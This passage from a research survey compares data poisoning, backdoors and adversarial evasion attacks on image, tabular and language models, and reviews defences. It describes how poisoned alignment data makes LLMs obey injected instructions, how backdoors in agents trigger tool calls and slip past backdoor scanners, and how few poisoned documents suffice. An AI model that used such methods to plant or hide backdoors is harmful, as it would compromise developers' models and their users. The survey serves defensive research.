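can change the prediction. Here $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into standard deviations. With $\sigma=0.25$, a 90–10 split gives a certified radius of 0.32, while a 60–40 split gives 0.06. The prediction is the same in both cases, so poisoning can shrink the guarantee without changing the answer.

The researchers altered images of ships in CIFAR-10 by at most 0.03 per pixel and kept the labels correct. With the simplest robust training method, the average certified radius for ships fell from 0.52 to 0.06. It fell by 36% and 46% with two more advanced methods.

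The average perturbation that PGD needed also fell, from 1.75 to 0.13. Some of this drop could come from images that the poisoned model got wrong without any perturbation, since its accuracy on ships fell from 86% to 27%. But even if the researchers counted all of those as zero, the average for the remaining images would still have fallen from about 2.0 to 0.5, so evasion did get easier. Checking accuracy class by class would expose the attack, but overall accuracy across ten equally common classes would drop by only about six points.

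*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a less conspicuous way to undermine adversarial training. The attack strengthens the non-robust features of training images, which makes the images easier to classify. Suppose one strong feature averages 1 for the correct class, and 300 weak features average 0.1 each. A perturbation budget of 0.2 can turn each weak feature from 0.1 to −0.1, so a model adversarially trained on clean data learns to ignore the weak features.

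The poison raises the weak features to 0.3 in the training data. The same budget can now reduce them only to 0.1, which still indicates the correct class, so the model learns to rely on them. In new images these features are only 0.1, and a perturbation can change all 300 to −0.1. If the model gives each a weight of 0.1, their total contribution changes from 3 to −3 and outweighs the strong feature.

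On CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues changed every training image by up to 8/255 and then adversarially trained a ResNet-18 with the same limit. Clean accuracy rose from 82% to 88%, but accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of evasion attacks, fell from 47% to 35%. The same poison lowered accuracy under PGD by 12 to 14 points on five other architectures. As with deferred poisoning, a small share of poisoned data had almost no effect. When 80% of the images were clean, accuracy under PGD was 50.6%, the same as with entirely clean data.

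A robustness test at the usual perturbation budget would measure this loss of robustness, but a developer might not recognise it as an attack, because higher clean accuracy with lower robustness is a familiar trade-off in adversarial training. Comparing training and test robustness may not reveal the attack either. When *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) applied poison to both the training and test images, stronger poison reduced robust test accuracy but also narrowed the gap between training and test robustness.

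Training with a larger budget restores most of the protection. Tao and colleagues prove that twice the attacker's budget is always enough. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a budget of 14/255 worked best, raising accuracy under AutoAttack to 49% while clean accuracy fell to 80%.

### Poisoned alignment data and prompt injection

Poisoned training data can weaken language models in a similar way. In *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024) poisoned the data used for alignment, the training that teaches a model which responses people prefer. Each poisoned example joins two unrelated tasks, as a prompt injection would, and marks the answer to the second task as the better response. The model learns to drop its original task when another instruction appears in the data it is processing.

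The main experiments used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Shao and colleagues aligned each one on 1,000 ordinary examples, with or without another 100 poisoned ones. They then tested 49 combinations of original and injected tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation. The table gives the average success score, from 0 to 1, for completing the injected task without doing the original one.

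| Model | HH-RLHF data, clean | HH-RLHF data, poisoned | ORCA-DPO data, clean | ORCA-DPO data, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

A looser score also counts replies that complete both tasks. For Llama-3 on the HH-RLHF data, this score rose only from 0.55 to 0.66, so much of the increase in the table came from the poisoned model failing to complete its original task. The attack also worked on GPT-4o mini with a different fine-tuning method, raising the stricter score on HH-RLHF from 0.40 to 0.60.

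The researchers used the same injection method on the clean and poisoned models, so the attack became more effective without extra effort at inference. But the injection step doesn't involve a search, so the results don't show whether a method such as GCG would need fewer steps on a poisoned model.

The poisoned examples all use the same wording to separate the two tasks, which could count as a trigger. To test the effect of that wording, Shao and colleagues trained a model on it without an injected task. The stricter score for Llama-3 rose by 0.11, compared with 0.27 for the full attack. The fully poisoned model also became more vulnerable to injections with other separators or none, so it had learned more than a fixed phrase.

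General benchmarks didn't reveal the damage. Llama-3 scored 63.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after clean alignment and 63.6% after poisoned alignment. BAIT, a tool that scans language models for backdoors, gave the two versions almost identical scores and would have flagged both.

A developer could detect the change by running a prompt injection test before and after alignment. Averaged over the 49 task combinations, the stricter score for Llama-3 was 0.39 both before alignment and after clean alignment, but 0.66 after poisoned alignment. A single test of the finished model would be harder to interpret, since clean models also follow many injected instructions. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that tested 19 language models as agents, found that greater capability alone did not make a model resistant to prompt injection.

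Some poisoning would escape even a targeted test before release. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) examines an attack called FAB, in which the harmful behaviour stays hidden until someone fine-tunes the model. Developers who fine-tune a downloaded model would need to repeat the safety tests afterwards.

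## How do combined attacks compare with poisoning alone and evasion alone?

An attacker who can either plant an ordinary backdoor or search effectively for adversarial perturbations usually doesn't need to combine the two. On standard image benchmarks, simple backdoor triggers often work more than 95% of the time, and PGD can bring a normally trained model's accuracy close to zero. A combined attack is worthwhile only when the simpler attacks are ruled out, for example by a model trained to resist perturbations, a detector that looks for triggers, or a strict limit on visible changes to the input.

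Real attackers may not need to optimise. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples for which the detector's output was uncertain. The attackers had made them by simple means, such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

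### What the search can add to a backdoor

A search can make the change to the input smaller or less regular, which matters because a defender can learn a fixed trigger from labelled examples. Kaneko measured how many examples are needed when a trigger consists of several tokens that must all be present. The attacker and the defender needed about the same number, within one step on a scale of six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000. Longer triggers needed more examples, and 10,000 were usually too few for triggers of ten tokens.

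A defender with the model's parameters may be able to get these examples before an attack. Kaneko also searched for likely triggers and used the model's outputs to label them. The labels were good enough to reconstruct triggers of moderate length. A perturbation computed separately for each input leaves no single pattern to learn, although a detector may still flag it as unusual.

Protecting clean accuracy is usually a smaller benefit, because an ordinary backdoor lowers it only slightly. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analyse a simple classifier in which the loss of clean accuracy shrinks at least as fast as the square of the poisoned fraction, so halving a small fraction would cut the loss to about a quarter or less.

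Perturbation search also lets an attacker plant a backdoor that works only with an adversarial perturbation, as in AdvTrojan. Such a backdoor is harder for trigger detectors to find.

### Access, effort and the risk of discovery

Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities. Five are control of the training data, control of the model's parameters, control of test inputs, control of source code, and the ability to query the model. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction that stops the attacker from choosing the labels of the poisoned samples. The taxonomy treats the attacker's knowledge of the system separately.

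An attacker using an ordinary backdoor already needs access during both training and inference. Adding a perturbation search doesn't add a stage, but the attacker also needs the model's parameters, query access or a good surrogate. An evasion attacker needs much more additional access, because most combined attacks require influence over the victim's training. Functional homotopy is an exception, since the attacker weakens only a private copy of the model.

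How much this matters depends on who the attacker is. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a risk assessment tool that considers how feasible each attack is for a particular attacker, such as an employee or a customer, as well as how often it succeeds. An employee who trains the model may have everything AdvTrojan requires, but a customer who can only submit inputs can't use it, however high its success rate.

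Access at two stages also gives the defender two chances to discover the attack. Suppose a check of the training data catches the poison 20% of the time, and an independent filter on inputs catches the trigger 20% of the time. The chance that at least one of them works is

$$1-0.8\times0.8=36\%.$$

If a search makes the change to the input harder to notice and reduces the filter's detection rate to 5%, the total falls to 24%, but the total could rise if the search needs thousands of suspicious queries.

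Vassilev and colleagues note that methods for cleaning training data work better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of it. This is a particular problem for deferred poisoning, which has little effect unless the attacker alters a large share of the data.

### How many poisoned samples does a backdoor need?

A combined attack could also need less poisoned data, but recent experiments suggest that backdoors need very little of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the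 largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. How well the attack worked depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But the experiments covered only a few simple behaviours and didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives later safety training. In one test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

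The number of poisoned examples needed varies by behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors that make AI agents call software tools when a trigger appears. Across 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, no model trained on fewer than 750 poisoned examples learned the backdoor, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. The attack often succeeded with about 1,000 or more. When poisoned examples outnumbered ordinary ones, the behaviour no longer depended on the trigger and was easy to detect.

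Poisoning can also be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M (around 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images) at about $60. An attacker who can poison data scraped from the web therefore saves very little by using a search that only reduces the number of poisoned samples.

In Seddik and Seddik's analysis, an attacker can trade the amount of poison against the strength of the trigger. The attacker adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to a fraction $\pi$ of one class and gives those samples the label of the other class. In a linear classifier, this poison tilts the weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. Adding the trigger to an input then moves it a distance $\alpha$ in that direction, so its score changes by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$.

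A model that learns its own features can do more with the same poison. In their example, training adds a squared term that responds to the trigger, with a weight proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. A triggered input raises the squared feature by about $\alpha^2$, so the total effect is proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. Keeping the effect constant as $\pi$ shrinks gives

$$\alpha_{\text{linear}}\propto\pi^{-1/2},\qquad \alpha_{\text{feature}}\propto\pi^{-1/4}.$$

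With 100 times less poison, the linear classifier needs a trigger 10 times stronger, while the feature learner needs one only about 3.2 times stronger. For a classifier with 93% clean accuracy and a target success rate of 90%, their formulas give these strengths, in standard deviations of the data along the trigger:

| Share of the class poisoned | Linear classifier | Feature learner |
|---|---|---|
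| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |

Seddik and Seddik confirmed the two exponents on artificial data, some of which matched the averages and spread of real image classes. They also found that attacks on a neural network needed a weaker trigger when the network could learn features.

The theory doesn't fully explain why Souly and colleagues found that a constant number of poisoned documents was enough. With 250 documents, the poisoned fraction is about 22 times smaller for the 13-billion-parameter model than for the 600-million-parameter one, so the formula would require a trigger about 2.2 times stronger for the larger model. Yet the same kind of trigger worked at both sizes. The analysis does suggest that a combined attack could help when poison is scarce, since a search at inference might supply some of the strength that the trigger lacks, but Seddik and Seddik didn't study that case.

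### Poisoning and evasion on the same models

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) tests poisoning and evasion separately on the same models. A tabular foundation model is pretrained on many tables and classifies new rows by reading a set of labelled rows, called the context, without further training. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor by poisoning the context. The researchers used two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, to tell harmless network traffic from attacks in the CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT datasets, and ran every test with five random seeds.

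Ten poisoned rows in a context of 2,000 were enough for a strong backdoor. On CIC-IDS2017, the trigger made TabPFN-2.5 classify 95.9% of malicious rows as harmless, and TabICL misclassified 99.7%. With 40 poisoned rows, both reached 100%. With 400 poisoned rows, clean accuracy was still at least 99.8%.

For evasion, the researchers trained a surrogate to imitate each model's output probabilities, ran a version of PGD on the surrogate, and tested the resulting perturbations on the original model. They compared these perturbations with random noise of the same maximum size. On CIC-IDS2017, the PGD perturbations fooled TabPFN-2.5 up to 38 percentage points more often than noise did. For TabICL, the advantage over noise was 35 points at the smallest size limit but less than one point at the largest. On N-BaIoT, the PGD perturbations fooled XGBoost, a conventional method based on decision trees,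 up to 52 points more often than noise did.

The two attacks were tested under different conditions, so these results don't show that poisoning is the stronger attack. The main trigger set the chosen features to 10 standard deviations above their average, while the evasion attack could change each feature by at most 0.5. The backdoor succeeded only when the model classified malicious traffic as harmless, whereas any changed prediction counted as successful evasion. The evasion search could also change every feature freely within its limit, so some of the perturbed rows may not correspond to traffic that anyone could send.

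The backdoor's success rate on XGBoost was zero, but the researchers had trained that model on clean data. The result shows that the trigger alone doesn't mislead the model, and it isn't evidence that XGBoost resists poisoning.

### The designs side by side

The table compares the main designs with ordinary evasion and ordinary backdoors.

| Attack | Access | Poisoned samples | Change to the input | Search effort | Traces |
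|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion alone | Inputs, plus parameters, queries or a surrogate | None | Small, usually different each time | A search for each input | Unusual inputs, sometimes many queries |
| Backdoor alone | Training data or process, and inputs | From 10 table rows to about 1,000 text examples in recent tests | Fixed trigger, often conspicuous | None at inference | Poisoned data, a repeated trigger, a response to it in the model |
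| Joint optimisation | Training process and inputs | Copies of the perturbed input in each round of retraining | Can be very small | Usually up to 20 rounds of search and retraining | Sharp bends in the loss near the target input |
| AdvTrojan | Training process and inputs | 10% to 20% of the data, by its designers' estimate | Trigger and perturbation | About five PGD steps on the attacker's own model | A fixed patch on every attacked input |
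| Functional homotopy | Parameters or a surrogate, and inputs | None in the victim's data | Added tokens | Retraining a copy, then often 1,000 or more iterations per request | Unusual text, but no change to the victim model |
| Re-activation | A known trigger and inputs, plus parameters, queries or surrogates | As for the original backdoor | Trigger and a small change | One search for all inputs | Remains of the backdoor, a repeated trigger |
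| Deferred poisoning | Training data, then inputs | At least 40% of the data for a clear effect | Smaller than for ordinary evasion | Hours to make the poison, then an ordinary search | Lower accuracy on clean and noisy images |

### Designing a fair test

A comparison between combined and pure attacks should meet five conditions:

- **Equal access.** If the combined attacker can poison data and search for perturbations, the test should include an attacker who does both separately.
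- **Equal compute.** The count should include failed searches and the training of any extra models. Poisoning alone can also make use of more compute. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), a search for better sets of poisoned examples achieved success rates of 72%, 92% and 74% on three behaviours, compared with 42%, 58% and 41% for the best competing selection method.
- **Equal perturbation budget.** The budget should limit the total distance from the clean input, including the trigger.
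- **Several seeds.** In *SilentCall*, the random seed decided whether the model learned the backdoor when the number of poisoned examples was near the minimum. A single run could therefore make the same attack look excellent or useless.
- **A clean-model control.** The same search should also target a model trained without poison. If a defender has treated the poisoned model, the clean one needs the same treatment.

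Suppose an attacker may poison 250 of a hypothetical image classifier's 50,000 training images. In the first comparison, poisoning alone and evasion alone each get 100 units of compute and may change each pixel by up to 4/255. The combined attack gets 1,000 units and may change each pixel by up to 4/255 for the trigger and another 4/255 for the search. In the second comparison, every attack gets 1,000 units and may change each pixel by up to 4/255 in total.

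| Attack | Unequal budgets | Equal budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion alone | 45% | 62% |
| Poisoning alone | 60% | 70% |
| Combined attack | 90% | 80% |

The combined attack's lead over poisoning alone falls from 30 points to 10. Suppose the 10-point lead is an average over five seeds, the same five for both attacks. The combined attack scores 74%, 78%, 80%, 83% and 85%, and poisoning alone scores 60%, 66%, 71%, 75% and 78%. The differences are 14, 12, 9, 8 and 7 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 14 points. If the two attacks had used unrelated seeds, the interval would be about 1 to 19 points, so using the same seeds makes the comparison more precise.

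The clean-model control runs the combined attack's search against a clean model to measure how much the poison adds. If the search succeeds on 58% of images, the poison adds 22 points. If it succeeds on 78%, nearly all of the attack's success is ordinary evasion.

The combined attack still has to beat an attacker who keeps the two methods separate, trying the trigger first and running an ordinary search on any image where it fails. Suppose that with half the compute each, the trigger works on 65% of images and the search on 55%. If their failures are independent, at least one works on

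$$1-0.35\times0.45\approx84\%$$

of images, which is better than the combined attack's 80%. If the search works only on images that the trigger already fools, the total stays at 65%. The test therefore has to measure how much the failures overlap.

### How close do published studies come?

None of the main studies of combined attacks meets all five conditions. Yang and colleagues came closest to equal compute, but only their chain had access to the earlier checkpoints. Wang and colleagues left failed attempts out of their iteration counts for functional homotopy.

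Pang and colleagues compared the three attacks reasonably fairly in their leverage experiment, where all three had to reach the same confidence. Their amplification test didn't give the attacks equal access, and they attribute the joint attack's higher confidence to a "stronger threat model". They used the same hyperparameters for all three attacks, which doesn't guarantee equal compute.

In the AdvTrojan experiments, the input changes were nearly equal because the comparison images carried a misplaced trigger. The re-activation experiments did not meet the budget condition or include the full clean-model control. The deferred poisoning study did both, although its PGD search was weak.

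Nassiri and colleagues used several seeds, a noise control and the same data for every model, but never combined the two attacks. Combining them in this setup would take little compute, because changing the context doesn't require retraining the model. Researchers could plant a weak trigger in the context, search for perturbations starting from triggered rows, and repeat the search with a clean context.

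## Which defences cover training and inference together?

A defender who collects training data from the internet and accepts inputs from anyone has to worry about both poisoning and evasion. Separate defences against the two can interfere with each other. For example, adversarial training, the standard protection against evasion, sometimes makes a backdoor much easier to plant.

### How protection against evasion can strengthen a backdoor

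Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained networks on poisoned data, with and without adversarial training. They pasted a small patch onto some images of the target class and left the labels correct. The correct labels make the poison hard to spot but also weak, because an ordinary network can learn to recognise those images without using the patch.

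| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training also let the attacker use less poisoned data. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, the backdoor worked 15% of the time after ordinary training and 89% after adversarial training. Even a single-pixel trigger worked 70% of the time on the adversarially trained network, compared with 31% on the ordinary one.

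Weng and colleagues attribute this to robust features. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore features that small perturbations can reverse, but a perturbation budget of 0.03 can only dim a white patch's pixels from 1 to 0.97. The patch still reliably predicts the target class, and the network relies on it more after learning to ignore many other features.

This explanation doesn't cover a trigger that only removed the blue from a small area. The researchers consider it a non-robust feature, but it also became more effective, with its success on CIFAR-10 rising from 34% to 72%. In its meta-review of the paper, NeurIPS (2020) favoured the narrower claim that robust models rely on different features and therefore pick up triggers consistent with the class label.

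Certified training had the same problem. Interval bound propagation (IBP) trains a network so that a proof can rule out adversarial examples near many of its inputs. On CIFAR-10 with 0.5% poisoning, IBP reached 26% certified accuracy, but backdoor success rose from 82% to 100%. The certificate doesn't rule out the backdoor because it covers only small changes to a trained model's input, and the backdoor patch is a larger change.

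Adversarial training can also affect defences against backdoors. Weng and colleagues tested two methods that look for poisoned images by their effect on a network's inner activations. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, the share of removed images that were really poisoned was lower with adversarial training, at 50% instead of 82% for one method and 48% instead of 100% for the other. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger, worked better on the adversarially trained network. After treatment, a complex watermark trigger still worked 1% of the time on that network, compared with 39% on the ordinary one. However, the ordinary networks in all these comparisons were trained on mislabelled poison and the adversarially trained ones on correctly labelled poison, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

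### Matching the perturbation to the trigger

The trade-off depends on the trigger and on the perturbations used in training. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested adversarial training against six backdoors on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited by the $L_\infty$ norm, the $L_2$ norm, or how far they moved pixels. The paper calls training with the last kind spatial adversarial training.

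For a patch trigger, increasing the $L_\infty$ budget up to 12/255 made the backdoor more effective, as in the earlier study. At 16/255 the backdoor almost disappeared, but clean accuracy fell to about 70%. Spatial adversarial training removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy at about 85%, probably because moving pixels breaks up the patch.

The results differed for triggers spread across the whole image. Training with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255 was enough to suppress Blend, which adds a faint overlay, but spatial training didn't remove it even at the largest budget tested. Either method removed WaNet, which warps the image slightly.

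Adversarial training protected against the Blend backdoor attack better than training with random noise. Clean accuracy was about 87% with both noise of 16/255 and adversarial perturbations of 4/255, but the attack succeeded 31% of the time after training with noise and less than 5% after adversarial training.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the matching perturbation, so Gao and colleagues used both kinds of perturbation in composite adversarial training, which first moves the pixels of each training image and then adds an $L_\infty$ perturbation. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the success rate of almost every backdoor to below 10%, although a patch trigger partly survived when the attacker poisoned 5% or 10% of the data. They measured clean accuracy and backdoor success but not accuracy under PGD, so the experiments don't show how well the models resist evasion.

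### Removing images that are hard to perturb

The defender can also remove the most stubborn poison before adversarial training. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, present a method called A-ABL that does this in three stages:

1. Train an ordinary model briefly on all the data, including any poison.
2. Try to change the model's prediction for every training image with a small perturbation, usually five steps within a budget of 2/255. Discard the images that keep a low loss.
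3. Train a new model on the remaining images with adversarial training at 8/255.

The second stage works because a strong patch trigger holds an image firmly in the target class, while most clean images are easy to push out of their class. An automatic threshold separates the two groups, so the defender doesn't need to know how much of the data is poisoned. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, this reduced the poisoned share from 10% to 0.13%.

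The filter missed Blend completely, leaving its share at about 10%. The third stage countered Blend instead, because adversarial training suppresses faint triggers. The table shows averages over seven backdoors, with PGD at 8/255.

| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 83.4% | 46.7% | 59.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | A-ABL | 82.9% | 47.2% | 3.0% |
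| Traffic signs | Adversarial training | 89.2% | 61.7% | 55.4% |
| Traffic signs | A-ABL | 88.0% | 60.0% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial training | 41.7% | 20.9% | 58.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | A-ABL | 41.7% | 21.1% | 1.8% |

A-ABL therefore removes most of the backdoor risk with few added drawbacks for defenders who already planned to use adversarial training. For other defenders, the main drawback is adversarial training itself. Four defences aimed only at backdoors kept average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 between 88% and 91%, though each failed against at least one backdoor.

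The filter can also discard a lot of good data. On unpoisoned traffic signs, it removed about half of the images, which lowered clean accuracy by two percentage points. The defence did worst against WaNet at 20% poisoning, where clean accuracy fell to 72%, accuracy under PGD fell to 37%, and the backdoor still worked 14% of the time. WaNet adds two altered but correctly labelled images for every poisoned one, so the attacker had changed 60% of the training set.

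### Correcting the labels of poisoned images

In *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) count how many PGD steps it takes to change the prediction for each training image. Their defence, AIBD, treats the images that need the most steps as suspect. It keeps them in the training set but replaces their labels with the classes that PGD pushed them into.

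An adversarial perturbation search that starts from a triggered image can recover the correct label because it often deactivates the backdoor. Each of six backdoored CIFAR-10 models assigned at least 40% of the perturbed triggered images to their true class.

The defender has to estimate how many images to relabel. AIBD first relabels the 20% that took the most steps and briefly retrains the model. If clean accuracy drops, it has probably relabelled too many clean images, so it tries 18%, then 16%, and so on until accuracy stabilises.

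AIBD reduced average backdoor success on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 0.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to 85.3%. Giving the suspect samples random labels instead of the labels from PGD left backdoor success at 1.3% and lowered clean accuracy by nearly two more percentage points.

Yin and colleagues did not report accuracy under PGD. The final model trains on unperturbed images, so there is little reason to expect it to resist evasion better than an ordinary model. AIBD uses an evasion method to defend against poisoning, but it covers only the training phase.

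AIBD and A-ABL also report different results for Blend. Yin and colleagues identified 97% of its poisoned images by the number of perturbation steps each image needed, while Zhao and Wressnegger found them about as easy to perturb as clean images. Backdoor strength may explain the difference, since both groups found that images with stronger backdoors are harder to perturb, and Yin and colleagues trained without extra data augmentation because it would have weakened the backdoors. If so, the number of steps is a less reliable signal against an attacker who deliberately plants a weak backdoor.

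### Repairing a finished model

A-ABL and AIBD both require the defender to train the model. Niu and colleagues developed Progressive Unified Defense (PUD) for someone who receives a finished model and has a small set of images, some of which may be poisoned. After an initial statistical filter removes the most suspicious images, PUD repeats these steps:

1. Run an untargeted search on the model and fine-tune it on the resulting adversarial examples, with their correct labels.
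2. Fine-tune it on the unperturbed images to recover clean accuracy.
3. Average the parameters from successive rounds to produce a steadier model, called the teacher.
4. Set aside images that the teacher and the original model score very differently, and apply the statistical filter again.
5. Fine-tune the model to stop giving those images their poisoned labels.

The first step relies on a backdoored model's adversarial examples resembling its triggered images, though some later experiments did not find this resemblance. When they do resemble each other, training on adversarial examples with correct labels weakens the link between the trigger and the target class. As the backdoor fades, the same step becomes ordinary adversarial training.

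In the fourth step, PUD compares the two models' class scores by cosine similarity. Suppose there are two classes and the first is the target. For a poisoned image, the original model might give scores of $(5,1)$ and the teacher $(1,5)$, which have a similarity of

$$\frac{5\cdot1+1\cdot5}{\sqrt{26}\,\sqrt{26}}\approx0.38.$$

For a clean image, scores of $(1,5)$ and $(1.5,4)$ have a similarity of 0.99. On CIFAR-10, this comparison and the statistical filter together found at least 499 of 500 poisoned images for each of three backdoors.

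PUD reduced the success rate of five backdoors on CIFAR-10 from at least 99% to between 0.3% and 1.4%, with clean accuracy between 92% and 94%. If the defender has images known to be clean, one round of the first two steps is almost as effective.

The evidence on evasion is less convincing. Niu and colleagues report that PUD had 76% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 77% for adversarial training. But adversarial training scored only 45% to 49% in tests by Weng and colleagues and by Zhao and Wressnegger, which suggests that the PGD search was weaker in Niu and colleagues' test. In a separate experiment on a model repaired after a Blend attack, PUD's accuracy under PGD was 59%.

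For these results, Niu and colleagues tested removal with the original trigger. A search that starts from that trigger can often find a new one that works on a repaired model, but they did not run such a search.

### Detecting a poisoned model by its sensitivity

Fares and Nandakumar (2024), in *Attack To Defend*, use perturbations to decide whether a model is poisoned at all. Their method, A2D, needs only the suspect model's predictions and a small set of clean images. It measures the share of clean accuracy that a model loses under perturbation:

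$$S=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{perturbed}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 27% has a sensitivity of 0.7.

The defender first trains a reference model on the clean images, which in the experiments were 2% of the training set, and then finds the smallest perturbation budget that brings this model's sensitivity close to 1. Next, the defender tests the suspect model on the same perturbed images and flags it if its sensitivity exceeds a threshold. Thresholds between 0.6 and 0.7 worked on all the datasets.

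Across seven types of backdoor, A2D correctly classified 87% to 100% of CIFAR-10 models and 95% to 100% of traffic-sign models. It was most useful against faint triggers and poisoned examples with correct labels, where several earlier detectors did no better than guessing. But the attackers had poisoned between 5% and 50% of the training data, so the results don't show how well A2D detects backdoors planted with much less poisoned data.

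The results add some evidence that a backdoored model is easier to evade than a clean one, at least with perturbations transferred from another model. Fares and Nandakumar also compared the neurons that respond most to a trigger with those that respond most to an adversarial perturbation. The two sets overlapped more in poisoned models than in clean ones, which is consistent with the perturbation search using part of the backdoor.

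An attacker who knows about A2D could try to make the poisoned model less sensitive. When Fares and Nandakumar added adversarial training to the attacker's objective, backdoor success fell substantially, and they conclude that reducing sensitivity conflicts with keeping the backdoor effective. But Weng and colleagues and Zhao and Wressnegger produced adversarially trained models with patch backdoors that worked almost every time. Those models might well pass a sensitivity test.

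### Few tests of both attacks at once

AdvTrojan shows that a model can resist triggers and perturbations separately but fail when an attacker combines them. The table lists what researchers have tested.

| Defence | Backdoor alone | Evasion alone | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training or retraining | Yes | Yes | Joint optimisation, with mixed results |
| STRIP with Neural Cleanse | Yes | No | Joint optimisation and AdvTrojan, with poor results |
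| Composite adversarial training | Yes | No | No |
| A-ABL | Yes | Yes | No |
| AIBD | Yes | No | No |
| PUD | Yes | Yes | No |
| A2D | Detection only | No | No |

Some of the backdoors in these studies involve a perturbation search, but only while the attacker prepares the poison. The label-consistent attack perturbs training images so that the model has to rely on the trigger, and A-ABL reduced its success rate on CIFAR-10 to 0.6%. AdvDoor uses a universal adversarial perturbation as its trigger, and PUD found 4,988 of the 5,000 poisoned images. In both attacks, the attacker only adds a known trigger at inference.

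AdvTrojan would also be a hard case for A2D and PUD, the two methods that work on finished models. A2D could give an AdvTrojan model a low sensitivity score because the model resists perturbations when the trigger is absent. PUD would search from images that mostly lack the trigger, so its adversarial examples might not expose the hidden weakness. A direct test would add the trigger to new images, run PGD from those images on the repaired model, and compare the result with PGD from images that carry the same patch in the wrong place.

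### Guarantees for poisoned data and altered inputs

A certificate can cover every combined attack within stated limits, including attacks that nobody has designed yet. Let $g(D,x)$ be the prediction for input $x$ after training on data $D$. A joint certificate for $r$ and $\epsilon$ guarantees that

$$g(D',x')=g(D,x)$$

whenever $D'$ differs from $D$ in at most $r$ examples and $x'$ is within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$.

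Voting is one way to get such a guarantee. Suppose a defender divides the training data into nine fixed groups and trains one model on each. For some input, seven models vote for class A and two for class B. Changing one training example affects only one model, so two poisoned examples can reduce the vote to 5–4 at worst, and A still wins.

Now suppose the training data is clean but the attacker can perturb the input. An evasion certificate shows that five of the seven votes for A can't change within the perturbation budget. The other two might switch, which again leaves A ahead by 5–4. The prediction is therefore safe against either two poisoned examples or the perturbation alone.

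An ensemble with separate certificates against poisoning and perturbation can still fail when an attacker uses both. Suppose it votes 7–2 for class A over class B. If a perturbation switches two votes, one poisoned example can switch a third, and B wins 5–4. For a joint certificate, the defender has to count the votes that an attacker could change by using both methods together.

BagFlip (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) uses a vote among models to get a certificate that covers training and inference together. Each model trains on a random sample of the data, called a bag, and the method randomly changes, or flips, some feature values in the training examples and the test input. The final prediction is the class with the most votes.

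A simplified version, with flips only in the test input, shows how the certificate works. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, each bag contains 50 draws from them, and the attacker can change one example. The chance that a bag misses the changed example is

$$0.999^{50}\approx95.1\%.$$

The attacker might control every vote from the other 4.9% of bags.

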